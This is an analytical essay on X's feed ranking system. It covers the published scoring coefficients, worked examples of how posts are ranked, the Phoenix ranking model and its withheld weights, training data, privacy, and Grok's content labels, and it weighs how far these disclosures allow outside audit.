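The real ranking coefficients belong to the scoring formula, which, written out term by term, is

S = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each c is the coefficient for that action. Several adjustments then change S before the recommender sorts the posts. X has replaced the model since 2023 but kept this additive form. Outside readers disagree about how many terms it now has. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number at about sixty in August 2026, while Mick counted 31 scores in December.

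A few terms are not probabilities. The August formula adds 0.004 for each second the model predicts the viewer will spend on a post, so ten seconds add 0.04, as much as a 0.08 probability that the viewer will like it (unless the system rescales the prediction first). Narayanan had been glad to find no such term in the 2023 formula, because people linger over trashy posts that they would never share. Other predictions have a coefficient of zero, such as whether the viewer will click through to the author's profile.

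### What X published, and when

Twitter published its first set of coefficient values in 2023, in a README separate from the code. In January 2026, X released the new system without its values. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the company left them out "for security reasons". A copy of the early 2026 scoring code in skills.sh's *x algo scoring* names each coefficient but gives no values, and it passes the result to a normalising step in a file that X also left out. X published the values in its August release. Antipov and Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, both list the same values from the configuration file.

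| Action | 2023 README, as revised | August 2026 | December 2026, according to Mick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | Not given |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for some posts by mutual follows) | 20 for mutual follows |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | None listed | None listed |
| Copying the post's link | None | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 | −55.72 |
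| Muting the author | −74, shared | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74, shared | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 2023 values for negative actions come from the software vendor PostEverywhere, which cites the README of April that year.

Only the ratios between coefficients affect the order of posts. If X multiplied every coefficient by ten, every score would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same. Between 2023 and August 2026, the reply coefficient fell from 27 times the like coefficient to 10 times, and the report coefficient fell from 738 times the like coefficient to 468 times.

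The new coefficients do not establish that X now cares less about conversation. Foreground Digital points to a comment above the coefficients in X's code, according to which each value reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. A rare action needs a large coefficient to affect the score. If the new model predicts replies more often than the old one did, a smaller coefficient could give replies the same influence. Differences in frequency may also explain why a mute has nearly twice the coefficient of a block, which would make little sense if the coefficients measured only how much each action should count against a post.

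The coefficients also change over time. Mick recorded the coefficient for "not interested" at −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each increased its magnitude by exactly 10 per cent. Over the same period, the coefficient for a click fell from 0.4 to 0.274.

### Twenty-seven likes or twenty-seven retweets

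The 2023 coefficients were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so a reply's coefficient was 27 times that of a like and 13.5 times that of a retweet. Press reports often wrongly put the value of a reply at "27 retweets", as Engadget did in January 2026.

Both figures are probably right for different versions of the README. Messing, who wrote within days of the release, relied on the file as Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, had found it on 31 March. He reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Narayanan soon noted that Twitter had changed the file once. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* and the explainer *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* both give 13.5 for a reply, which is half of 27. If Twitter halved the reply coefficient in that early edit, a reply went from 27 retweets (54 likes) to 13.5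 retweets (27 likes), and the coefficient of 75 did not change.

This is an inference, since none of these accounts documents the edit, but it explains why the number 27 is attached to both likes and retweets. Even *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) attributes a figure of 27 likes to Messing, although his article has 27 retweets.

### Two posts and two viewers

In the example below, posts P and Q are candidates for both viewer A and viewer B. The example uses the August 2026 coefficients and invented probabilities, and it includes only four actions. Each cell gives the probability followed by its contribution to the score.

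| | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copied link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A, post P | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.02 → 0.100 | 0.001 → 0.020 | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.147 |
| Viewer A, post Q | 0.20 → 0.100 | 0.004 → 0.020 | 0.001 → 0.020 | 0.0002 → −0.047 | 0.093 |
| Viewer B, post P | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.005 → 0.025 | 0.001 → 0.020 | 0.0005 → −0.117 | −0.022 |
| Viewer B, post Q | 0.20 → 0.100 | 0.004 → 0.020 | 0.001 → 0.020 | 0.0002 → −0.047 | 0.093 |

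Post P ranks above post Q for viewer A but below it for viewer B, even though the code, coefficients and posts are the same for both. The order differs because the model predicts a lower probability that B will reply to P, and a higher probability that B will report it, than it does for A.

Someone with the coefficients and the probabilities could see that either difference between A and B would have been enough to put P below Q in B's feed. If B were as likely as A to reply to P but the report probability stayed at 0.0005, P would score 0.053, still below Q. If B were as unlikely as A to report P but the reply probability stayed at 0.005, P would score 0.072, also below Q. So no single prediction explains why P ranked below Q, and an honest account would include both.

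No one could work out any of this from the coefficients alone. A list of coefficients can also mislead by itself. In the table, copying the link has the largest positive coefficient, but for viewer A it adds less to P's score than likes do, because the model's predicted probability of it is so low.

Changing a coefficient can still change the order. Viewer A is twice as likely to like Q as P, so a larger like coefficient favours Q. At December's value of 0.708, P leads by 0.167 to 0.135. If X raised only that coefficient above about 1.03, Q would come first.

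### One report and 468 likes

Within a day of the August release, people were writing that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told followers on 13 August that "One report can destroy your entire post." *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* makes the same mistake with the 2023 numbers when it equates 150 likes with one reply that the author engages with.

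The formula multiplies each coefficient by the chance that a particular viewer will take the action. It does not count likes or reports, so a post with 10,000 likes gets no bonus of 5,000. X's developers added an explanation to the code on 14 August. According to Antipov, it gives the average probability of a report as more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On those figures, the average report term offsets less than 47 per cent of the average like term (468 divided by 1,000), a substantial penalty but far smaller than the one in the headlines.

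The effect of an actual report is harder to determine. It can enter the training data and change later predictions. According to Antipov, X's comments in the code state that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly adds that coordinated reports could still matter through moderation or other systems outside the formula. Social Media Today warns that an account that users report or block will suffer "significant reach penalties", but then says that the penalties apply only to the viewer concerned.

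### Why a doubled score is not doubled reach

Treating the score as a measure of audience is a second mistake, because a higher score gains a post nothing unless it moves the post above another in somebody's feed. Reach is the combined result of many such rankings, and each can affect later ones. A post that gets into more feeds collects more reactions, which change the model's predictions for the next viewers. Messing thought that the first few minutes after posting strongly affected who would see a tweet later. Narayanan said that, because of this feedback, Twitter's 2023 multipliers of 2 and 4 for subscribers could have raised reach by less than a factor of two or by more than a factor of four, depending on the user and the tweet. The effect on reach of every multiplier in the 2026 code is uncertain for the same reason.

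### After the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found five adjustments that the August version applies after the weighted sum. One change to the sum itself, for mutual follows, belongs with them because it also depends on who wrote the post. Below, P and Q are original posts by accounts that viewer A follows, unless stated otherwise.

If the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is not a reply or a repost, X raises the reply coefficient from 5 to 20. If this applied to Q, its reply term would rise from 0.020 to 0.080 and its score to 0.153, just above P's 0.147. The bonus adds little to the score of a friend's post if the predicted probability of a reply is low.

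Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the July change in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). He wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of users seeing ragebait, because angry replies led people to see more of it. He described the change as a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts, but the published code adds 15 to the coefficient, which quadruples it.

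**Negative scores.** If the unwelcome predictions outweigh the welcome ones, the score is negative, and the recommender converts it to a value in a narrow range just above zero. Viewer B's score of −0.022 for P would become a very small positive number. P would still rank below every post that started at zero or above, and posts with negative scores would keep their order relative to each other.

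**New authors.** The recommender can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around 15th or 16th place. In August, the author had to have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 impressions. Antipov adds that the post could be at most 24 hours old and that some settings depended on the viewer's experiment group. By December, according to Mick, the follower limit was 50,000 and X was trying these posts only on people who read the language they were written in. A viewer who finds an obscure stranger's post near 16th place can't tell whether this mechanism or the post's score put it there.

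**Repeated authors.** The recommender multiplies the score of each further post by the same author by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of that author's posts ranked above it. The second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent, and no post falls below 25 per cent. If P were its author's second post in the batch, its score for viewer A would drop from 0.147 to 0.092, a hair below Q. Foreground Digital advises authors to avoid the penalty by not posting in bursts. But what matters is whether two posts are candidates for the same viewer at the same time, and posts written hours apart can be.

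**Out-of-network posts.** The recommender multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. If viewer A did not follow P's author, P's score for A would be 0.110, still above Q's. The same multiplier applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow, so "out-of-network discount" is a slightly misleading name. X has also written a multiplier of 0.00001 for brand-new users, off by default, which would remove nearly all posts by accounts they don't follow from their feeds.

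Finally, the recommender reduces repetition among roughly the top 150 posts with a determinantal point process, a method that chooses a set of posts by weighing their scores against their similarity to one another. X set this balance to 0.65, on a scale where 1 would use only scores and 0 would favour variety. A post can therefore be dropped because it resembles a higher-scoring one. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the recommender then sorts the chosen posts by score again, so this step mainly affects which posts make the list.

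The order on the screen can still differ from this one, because the component that inserts advertisements can move posts to keep advertisements away from unsuitable posts.

All of these mechanisms except the treatment of negative scores depend on something other than the viewer's predicted reaction to the post: who the author is, what else the author posted, how many people have seen the post, or what the other candidate posts are like. A user who knew every probability for one post still could not explain its position without knowing about the other candidates.

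### Does publishing the numbers help people game the feed?

X did not explain its "security reasons" for withholding the coefficients in January, but the usual worry is that people who know what a formula rewards can game it. Narayanan listed this as a risk of Twitter's first release. Marketers paid attention to the August numbers. Within days, Social Media Today was telling brands that the best way to maximise reach on X was to optimise for re-sharing, and Foreground Digital advised them to "make posts people forward".

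But people also game ranking formulas they cannot see. Facebook overhauled its News Feed in 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official that autumn to say that publishers' most divisive material was going viral, which gave them a reason to make more of it. One post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care struggled. No major platform had published its engagement formula then, but publishers could learn what Facebook's formula rewarded by watching which posts did well.

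The case suggests that the formula creates the incentive and that keeping the formula secret does not remove it. Publishing the exact numbers could still speed up the process, or help small operators who lack BuzzFeed's data.

The formula gives some protection against manipulation because it scores only the predicted behaviour of each viewer. An author cannot collect 20 points by getting a friend to copy a link. To benefit, the author has to change the model's predictions, which generally means changing what many people do. Mick found that X's code names a check for "copy link bait", which suggests that some authors do ask for copied links. Foreground Digital's claim that nobody can beg for a copied link as they can for a like therefore looks too optimistic.

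Narayanan himself answered the objection by saying that platforms can detect gaming and make their recommenders more resistant to it, though he doubted that Twitter still had enough engineers. X has since done some of this. In November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and by early December it was checking them for the top 200 candidates while building a feed. X says of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick could not confirm that the penalty was live, because the last switch is missing from the public code. People baited others into replying long before the August release, so the timing does not prove that the release caused more baiting.

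Publication also lets outsiders test the formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* rebuilt the 2023 version and ran it in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Because the formula adds its terms together, a post that people are likely to like and repost can score well even if hardly anyone is likely to reply to it or quote it. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement for those linking to low-credibility sites and 46 per cent for those linking to high-credibility ones. Changing the coefficients did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies or quotes worked much better. A simulation cannot establish that the same would happen on X, but outsiders could not have compared the two remedies without the published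 formula.

On balance, the risk of gaming is a weak reason to keep the coefficients secret. An author who knows that a reply counts for 5 still has to write something people will answer. Gaming is a better reason to withhold a spam filter's thresholds, because a spammer who knows a threshold can stay just under it. X seems to have reached a similar view about the coefficients, since it withheld them in January but published them in August and has kept the file up to date.

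The defences against gaming make a feed harder to explain, because Grok, rather than a written rule, decides which posts are bait. If Grok put the reply label on P and the penalty was active, P would lose its reply term and score 0.047 for viewer A, well below Q. Without the label, P would score 0.147 and rank first. The published coefficients are the same in both cases, so a reader would need to know how Grok had judged the post to explain its rank.

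## The trained model and its learned weights

The coefficients in the ranking formula multiply probabilities that come from the ranking model. X has published a lot about how this model is built but much less about what it has learned.

### From a history to a probability

Phoenix, the ranking model in the newer repository, starts from the viewer's past behaviour. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, that includes likes, replies, time spent on posts and visits to profiles, as well as blocks and mutes. The model represents each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a large table of learned weights. For each lookup, X uses several hash functions (formulas that turn an ID into a row number), so two IDs are unlikely to share all their rows.

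The model then works out how much each past action should count for the candidate it is scoring. This step is called attention, and it is the central operation of a transformer. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share that past action i receives is

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is a list of numbers computed from the candidate, kᵢ is a list computed from the past action, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

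Suppose a viewer has liked a football clip, replied to a friend's photo and muted a politician, and the candidate is another football clip. If the three products are 2, 0 and 0, the liked football clip gets about 79 per cent of the attention and the other two actions split the rest. The model blends information from the history in those proportions, repeats the process in each layer, and then converts the result into a probability for each action the viewer might take.

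All of this is in the code, but the model computes q and k by multiplying embeddings by further tables of learned weights. If those tables held different numbers, the products could be 0, 0 and 2, and the muted politician would dominate a prediction about football.

X ported the transformer in Phoenix from Grok-1, but Phoenix learns to predict what users do, whereas a chatbot learns to predict text. The shared design has led some people to describe the feed loosely, as if the chatbot were reading it. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget in February 2026 that a post's score now depends on "how likely Grok thinks that you would like and share a post". The same design can produce either kind of model, depending on the training, so it reveals little about what a particular model has learned.

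Many users drew conclusions from the design anyway. Engadget found one post, with more than 350,000 views, that said the algorithm would reward people who "conversate". Another advised users to stick to their niche because "topic switching hurts your reach". That could be true, but checking it would require the learned weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said users "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released."

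### From hand-made features to a sequence of actions

The formula that Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023 already used predicted probabilities. Lazzaroni's description of the 2023 system as a hard-coded calculation from the number of likes, shares and replies a post had received is therefore not quite right. The main change since then is in the model's inputs.

The older ranker's inputs were features, quantities that engineers had defined in advance. helloai puts their number in the hundreds. For example, someone at Twitter chose to measure an account's position in the network of followers with the reputation score, and training then determined how much the model relied on that score. A reader with the list of features could at least see what information the model received.

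Musk announced in May 2025 that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the algorithm. In the code that X released that September, Phoenix was an alternative ranking model, off by default, but by January 2026 it was the main ranker.

Phoenix takes the sequence of a viewer's actions directly as input. If she likes an author's jokes but scrolls past his political posts, the model can use that pattern only if it learns it during training, and no engineer names the pattern. X says in its README that doing without manual features makes its data pipelines and servers much less complex. It also means that outsiders no longer have a list of features to read.

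Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI called the new code "less transparent than one might initially assume" for this reason. The tag in the 2023 code showed only that Twitter was measuring how Musk's posts performed, so Wiedemann overstated his example when he said that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for them. His argument is stronger, because people could find the tag and ask about it, and Twitter had to answer, whereas if a transformer learned to favour somebody's posts, the code would contain no such tag.

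Thickstun said that even X's own engineers were becoming less able to see how decisions are made. Nobody can read a decision off the learned weights, but X's engineers, unlike outsiders, can run the production model on real user histories and measure what it does.

X's claim to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" applies only to the predictions. The August 2026 version still multiplies scores by numbers that people chose. Antipov also lists SimClusters, a holdover from the older system, as a source of out-of-network posts alongside Phoenix. In the 2025 code, SimClusters sorted some 20 million accounts into about 145,000 communities.

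X blocks attention between candidate posts so that they don't affect each other's predictions. This would make the model easier to test, because a tester could change one post without changing the predictions for the rest.

X also reuses some of the model's predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August system stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. If the viewer refreshes within that time and at least 500 are available, the system uses the stored scores instead of running the model again. A viewer who likes three cat videos and refreshes immediately may therefore get a ranking that doesn't reflect those likes. To explain that ranking, someone would need her history from before she liked the videos.

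### Which learned weights are public

In 2023, Twitter released code for training its ranker but not the trained ranker. The September 2025 release included code that called two ranking models, but not the models themselves. In January 2026, the Phoenix folder that X (2026) published contained definitions of the retrieval and ranking models, scripts to run them, and tests. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test alternative recommenders, told Engadget that outsiders had the code but lacked the trained model it depends on. He could not reproduce X's recommender from what the company had released.

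X partly answered him in May by releasing the miniature model. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter for engineers, calls it a toy and guesses that the production model is about ten times larger in every dimension. Outsiders can run the miniature model on a sample of sports posts that X supplies, to check that candidates are isolated from one another and to watch the embedding lookups. But its predictions don't show what the production model would predict.

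The size of the download suggests what such a model consists of. A standard transformer layer that works with lists of 256 numbers has roughly 12 × 256², or about 800,000, learned weights. Two layers have about 1.6 million, which take up about 6 megabytes at four bytes each. The download is about 3 gigabytes, so the layers account for well under 1 per cent of it. Most of the rest is probably embedding tables. If so, nearly all of the model's learned weights represent particular users, authors or posts, and very few determine how the model combines those representations.

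Accounts of the August release are harder to reconcile. Coleman said that outsiders could run the ranker, and Pensler repeats that the scoring and ranking systems work outside X. According to Antipov, X published the code that trains and serves Phoenix in production, plus synthetic data and reduced configurations for people without X's internal infrastructure. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, says that X published Phoenix's architecture but "not its trained numbers", and lists the live weights and retrieval indexes among the things X held back.

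These accounts are compatible if outsiders can run the production code but not the production model. The guide is anonymous, which makes it weak evidence, but Antipov's description matches it, and X has not announced a release of the production weights. So the miniature model from May appears to be the only trained version of Phoenix that X has published.

*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's announcement that people should be able to answer for themselves "why they see particular content". But nobody outside the company can answer that for a ranked post without the model that produced its probabilities.

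### The checkmark as a model input

The 2023 code applied fixed multipliers for the paid blue checkmark. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, the checkmark is instead an input to the ranking model, so its effect depends on the learned weights.

A much simpler model shows why that is so uninformative. Let m measure how well a post matches the viewer's history, from 0 to 1, and let v be 1 if the author has a checkmark and 0 otherwise. The model predicts the probability of a like as

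p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bm + cv))

If training has set a to −3 and b to 2, and the match is 0.5, the probability without a checkmark is 0.12. With a checkmark, it is 0.18 if c is 0.5 and 0.08 if c is −0.5. The code is the same in both cases, so a reader can see that the checkmark goes into the formula but not whether it raises or lowers the probability.

A real ranking model has no single number like c to look up. The checkmark's effect can depend on all the model's other inputs, so it might help a post with a viewer who often likes paying accounts and hurt it with one who mutes them. The checkmark can also change several predictions, with opposing effects on the score. With the August 2026 coefficients, raising the probability of a like by one percentage point adds 0.005 to a score, while raising the probability of a mute by a hundredth of a percentage point subtracts 0.0059. A checkmark that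 did both would lower the score even though it made a like more likely.

The 2023 multipliers put subscribers' posts in front of more people, and those people's reactions could have become training data for later models. A model trained on them would have learned to predict likes for accounts with checkmarks if people enjoyed the posts, or to predict that people would scroll past if they didn't care about them. Twitter's old rule could therefore still be helping or hurting subscribers in the feed, even after its removal from the code.

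It is unclear whether Phoenix takes the checkmark as an input. In the May 2026 README, X lists verification status among the details it attaches to each candidate, but describes the ranker's inputs only as the viewer's engagement history and the candidate posts.

Whether X still boosts subscribers' posts could have legal consequences. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it considered the checkmark deceptive, as it looks like verification but only requires a subscription. That decision did not concern ranking, but the consumer organisation BEUC argues that if a subscription boosts someone's posts, X may have to label those posts as advertisements. Whether subscribers still get a boost depends on learned weights that X has not published.

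### What the full weights would add

An outsider who had the production weights could test the checkmark's effect directly. Bekavac and Mayer describe a test that switches the verification status of matched candidates on and off and compares their scores. Repeating it with many different histories would show when the checkmark helps or hurts, and by how much.

A tester who switched only the checkmark would miss any effect that comes through the reputation score, which is another of the model's inputs. In the 2025 code, accounts flagged as verified also start with the maximum weight in the calculation behind that score. Testing with the histories of a thousand invented viewers could show that the checkmark can raise a post's score, but not that it usually does for real users of X.

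The same method works on a viewer's history. Suppose that removing last night's football clips lowers the predicted probability that she will like a new clip from 0.12 to 0.05. If that is enough to rank the new clip below the others it competes with, the football clips explain why it appeared. She still does not learn why the model connects the clips, which could be because of the sport, the author or the hour at which she watches. She could not learn this from the weights either, since they are millions of unlabeled numbers. Most people would probably be satisfied with knowing that the football clips led to the new one.

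But she could only get that answer by running the model on her own history, with the candidates and settings that X used at the time. *What's missing* also lists X's method for building a viewer's action history among the unpublished parts, so even if she had downloaded all of her data, she might not be able to convert it into the model's input format.

### The role of training data

The other large omission from X's release is the training data. Mohsen Foroughifar, who teaches business technologies at Carnegie Mellon, told Engadget that this data was one of the things he would most want to see, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever its designers do. Narayanan argued in 2023 that the data matters more than the algorithm because it contains the patterns of behaviour that the algorithm learns.

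Outsiders cannot get around this by training a model themselves. Twitter suggested in 2023 that they use simulated data, which Narayanan considered a good exercise for engineers but of limited use to anyone studying how information spreads. A model trained on simulated users learns whatever the simulation's author assumed about them. If the simulated users like posts with checkmarks, the model will favour checkmarks, and outsiders will learn nothing about X. The synthetic data in the August release has the same limitation.

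Real data might not be enough either. Bekavac and Mayer cite work by Hidasi and Czapp, who found that recommender research results change materially depending on which implementation of a method researchers use. Someone who retrained Phoenix from X's own code would avoid that problem but would still need X's training settings to come close to the production model.

The recommender also partly produces its own training data. People mostly react to what the feed shows them, so if earlier versions seldom showed a kind of post, the next version has few reactions to learn from. Narayanan lists this feedback loop among the three things that matter most to people interested in an algorithm's effects, along with its configuration and its trained models. He says that understanding the loop takes extensive research and experiments. Publishing the training data would help with that research, but it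 would not explain why any single post appeared, because each prediction depends on weights learned from the behaviour of a great many people.

Foroughifar's criticism has therefore held up best of those Engadget reported in February. Lazzaroni now has a model to run, though a very small one. Thickstun called the January code "redacted" and said that using it for auditing was "not really possible at all". The August release restored much of what was missing, including the coefficients. Bekavac and Mayer's work on the older repository also shows that a partial release can support a partial audit. But Thickstun's point about auditing still holds for the predictions themselves.

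### The privacy objection

Narayanan wanted more transparency but accepted that Twitter could not release its models or training data without violating users' privacy. For training data, this is hard to dispute. A viewer's history includes whom she has muted and blocked and how long she spent looking at particular posts. Removing her name would not protect her, because anyone could match the public replies and reposts in her history to her account and then read the rest.

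The case for withholding the learned weights is less obvious, and Narayanan did not explain how someone would extract personal information from them. In Phoenix, the risk is clearest in the embeddings. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the model combines a viewer's recent history with a lasting representation of each user. Someone with the complete model could look up a person's representation, pair it with posts about an illness or a political party, and see which ones the model predicts that person would like. This would not recover anything the person actually did, and some of the guesses would be wrong, but many people would still object to strangers being able to make them.

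Only testing would show how well it would work. Users who share rows in the table would have representations that are harder to tell apart, although X uses several hash functions partly to keep IDs distinct. A person's representation might also reveal little without the recent history that normally goes with it.

None of this justifies withholding everything. X could publish the transformer layers without the rows for individual users, and outsiders could run them on invented histories. The predictions would differ from the production model's, perhaps by a lot because the tables seem to make up so much of the model, but X could measure and publish the difference. X could also keep the model on its own servers and let approved researchers query it. The checkmark test needs only pairs of scores, and X could run it on real histories and release just the averages. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that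 researchers request this kind of evidence under the Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data for studying systemic risks.

Privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold the training data and a reasonable one to withhold the complete model, but a poor reason not to disclose whether paying for a checkmark raises a post's score.

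## The data and labels that the code reads

An outsider with a copy of the production model would still need the data it runs on. For every candidate post, the recommender reads data about the viewer, the author and many other people, and nobody outside X can see all of it.

### Who can see each input

| Input | What it includes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's actions | Likes, replies, mutes, profile visits, time spent on posts | The viewer can look up her likes and replies; X also has the actions that leave no visible trace |
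| Accounts and topics followed | Also which accounts follow her back | The viewer |
| Data about the request | IP address, posts already seen or served | Mostly X alone |
| Inferred interests | Scores for how well she matches a post | X |
| Other users' behaviour | Who liked, skipped or reported the post | Everyone sees the totals for likes, replies and reposts; X has the rest |
| The author's reputation score | A number based on the network of followers | X |
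| Labels on the post and its author | "Spam", "low quality" and so on | X and, since August 2026, some authors for their own posts |

X's help page *Our approach to recommendations* gives users a shorter list: the interests they choose when they join, what they follow, the posts they react to, the media they watch, and content popular in their network. Most of these are the viewer's own actions. X does not claim that the list is complete, and the list leaves out the author's reputation score.

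The interests that X infers for a viewer are hard to check. In the 2025 code, SimClusters gives each viewer and each post a number for every community of accounts, based on how strongly they relate to it. The recommender fetches a match score, calculated by multiplying the viewer's number for each community by the post's number and adding up the results. Bekavac and Mayer note that the release does not show what any community means. A viewer who learned that she belonged to community 81,204 would still not know which interests X had inferred.

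The record of posts she has already seen can also be wrong. In the May 2026 README, X lists "impression bloom filters" among the viewer data it fetches. A Bloom filter is a compact record that always matches items it contains but sometimes also matches items it doesn't. If the recommender uses it to remove posts she has seen, it will occasionally remove one she hasn't seen.

Coleman suggested in August that people give a chatbot X's source code and their own account data and ask what affects the visibility of their posts, Hutchinson reports. The chatbot could find the relevant rules, but it would have only one person's data, which is only part of what the code reads. Suppose a viewer liked six football clips last week. From her history, the chatbot could explain why she saw another football clip, but not why she saw that particular one. People with similar tastes may have liked it that afternoon,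 or a clip that matched her tastes better may have had a spam label. Her history doesn't include other people's likes or the labels on posts she was never shown.

The inputs also keep changing, so nobody can rebuild yesterday's feed without a stored record of them. X holds many of them together for a short time. The 2025 code writes each candidate's Grok annotations to the viewer's cache of scored posts, and the August 2026 version stores candidates for three minutes. Older inputs would have to come from logs, which Bekavac and Mayer list among the things researchers would have to request from X.

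### Grok's 13 annotations

In the September 2025 release, a component fetches 13 pieces of Grok's output for each post. Four mark gore, adult content, spam and violence. Another marks low quality, and a "slop score" presumably measures how far a post resembles mass-produced AI content. Six more describe the content: its main topic (in two formats), its tags, a marker for text recognition in images, a "sunny score" and its political inclination. The last piece holds the raw annotations. X can switch the component on or off from outside the code, and it is off by default.

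The published code shows that this output feeds the four filters that run after ranking, the ranking model, and one of the factors that adjust the score. But the release includes neither the prompts nor the label definitions, so a reader cannot tell whether "slop" means that an AI wrote the post, that the post is repetitive, or that its author is trying to get reactions. If Grok marked posts in one dialect as low quality more often than posts in another, the code would look the same. Such bias is a realistic concern, given the research Bekavac and Mayer cite showing that language models carry social and political biases into tasks such as detecting hate speech.

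A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, receives the message "safety blocklist" when it tries to open certain web addresses. The list includes nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com, so its criteria evidently go beyond what most people would call safety. In 2023, the readers who took "UkraineCrisisTopic" for a penalty on tweets about Ukraine also relied too much on a name.

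The published code does not fully show how X assigns its older labels either. The 2025 release contains rules that drop posts labeled DoNotAmplify, a label carried over from 2023, but does not show what triggers the label. It also includes the training code for a 2023 abuse classifier with eight named categories, although no released pipeline calls it. X withheld that classifier's learned weights and training data too, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that a researcher with access could have examined how such a model separates acceptable posts from abusive ones. The methods for doing so do not transfer easily to a large language model following a prompt.

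### The political label

The values of Grok's political inclination label include left, right and neutral. According to comments in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking" and "does not affect the recommendations". This fits the audit's finding that nothing in the release ranks or filters posts by the label.

Each time the recommender serves a feed, it can log how many left, right and neutral posts it included, together with the viewer's user ID. An entry might record 12 posts labelled "left", 3 labelled "right" and 20 labelled "neutral". One entry reveals little about the viewer, but a few months of them would show the political balance of what she sees, and perhaps of what she likes, because the feed responds to her behaviour. The logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on.

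European data protection law specially protects data about political opinions, and the Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling that uses such data. Bekavac and Mayer say that labelling the posts of identifiable people comes close to processing this kind of data. They do not allege a breach and could not determine whether the counts are used for advertising, profiling or training other models. To find out, a researcher would need the production value of the logging switch and a list of the systems that read the logs.

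As with the 2023 tag on Musk's tweets, staff could still use the counts when deciding whether to keep an experimental change, and the code cannot show whether they do. The code does show that X built a way to record the political leaning of what each person sees. Bekavac and Mayer say that X does not tell users about it.

### Why published prompts would not reproduce a verdict

If X published the prompts, readers would know what the company tells Grok to look for, which would answer many questions about what "slop" or "low quality" means. But they still could not confirm why a particular post received its label.

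A language model usually picks each word of its answer at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt and post can produce different answers. Suppose Grok would label a post as spam in 60 per cent of runs. If the system stored "spam", an auditor who runs Grok again has a 40 per cent chance of getting the opposite answer. A hundred runs would show that the post was borderline, but not which label the system had stored.

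X could remove much of this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word. An auditor would then need the exact model that X used at the time, and the published code shows that this can vary. In the August 2026 release, one component scores replies from zero to three, and a score of zero leads to a label. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a close reading of that component's files, the component uses a small Grok 4 model, with a Grok 4.1 model as a fallback. The auditor would have to know which model scored the reply.

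The remedy is to keep the original output, but X keeps only part of it. When the component stores a reason with the score, it saves only the last 500 characters of the model's reasoning. Onyx Digital Intelligence observes that the saved text may therefore start mid-sentence.

### Lists kept outside the code

Some inputs come from lists that X maintains elsewhere. An internal table has listed certain posts as "evergreen" since 2023, and the 2025 release added more ways to retrieve evergreen material. Three match it to viewers, one of them across national borders, and another searches for older videos from accounts the viewer follows. All are off by default, and the video search runs only as a test, with its results discarded.

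Posts on the "evergreen" list must still meet the 48-hour age limit to enter the ranked feed, but the list gives them extra routes to becoming candidates. The release does not show who or what chooses these posts. If X turned these routes on, a viewer could see a stranger's post because it was on a list that neither she nor its author knew about.

The code also recognises gold, grey and legacy verification, besides the paid blue checkmark. It copies these flags from another service, so a reader cannot see who assigns them or why. According to X's help pages, grey verification is for governments, officials and multilateral organisations. Grey verification affects how the August 2026 system treats replies.

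### Different rules for followers and strangers

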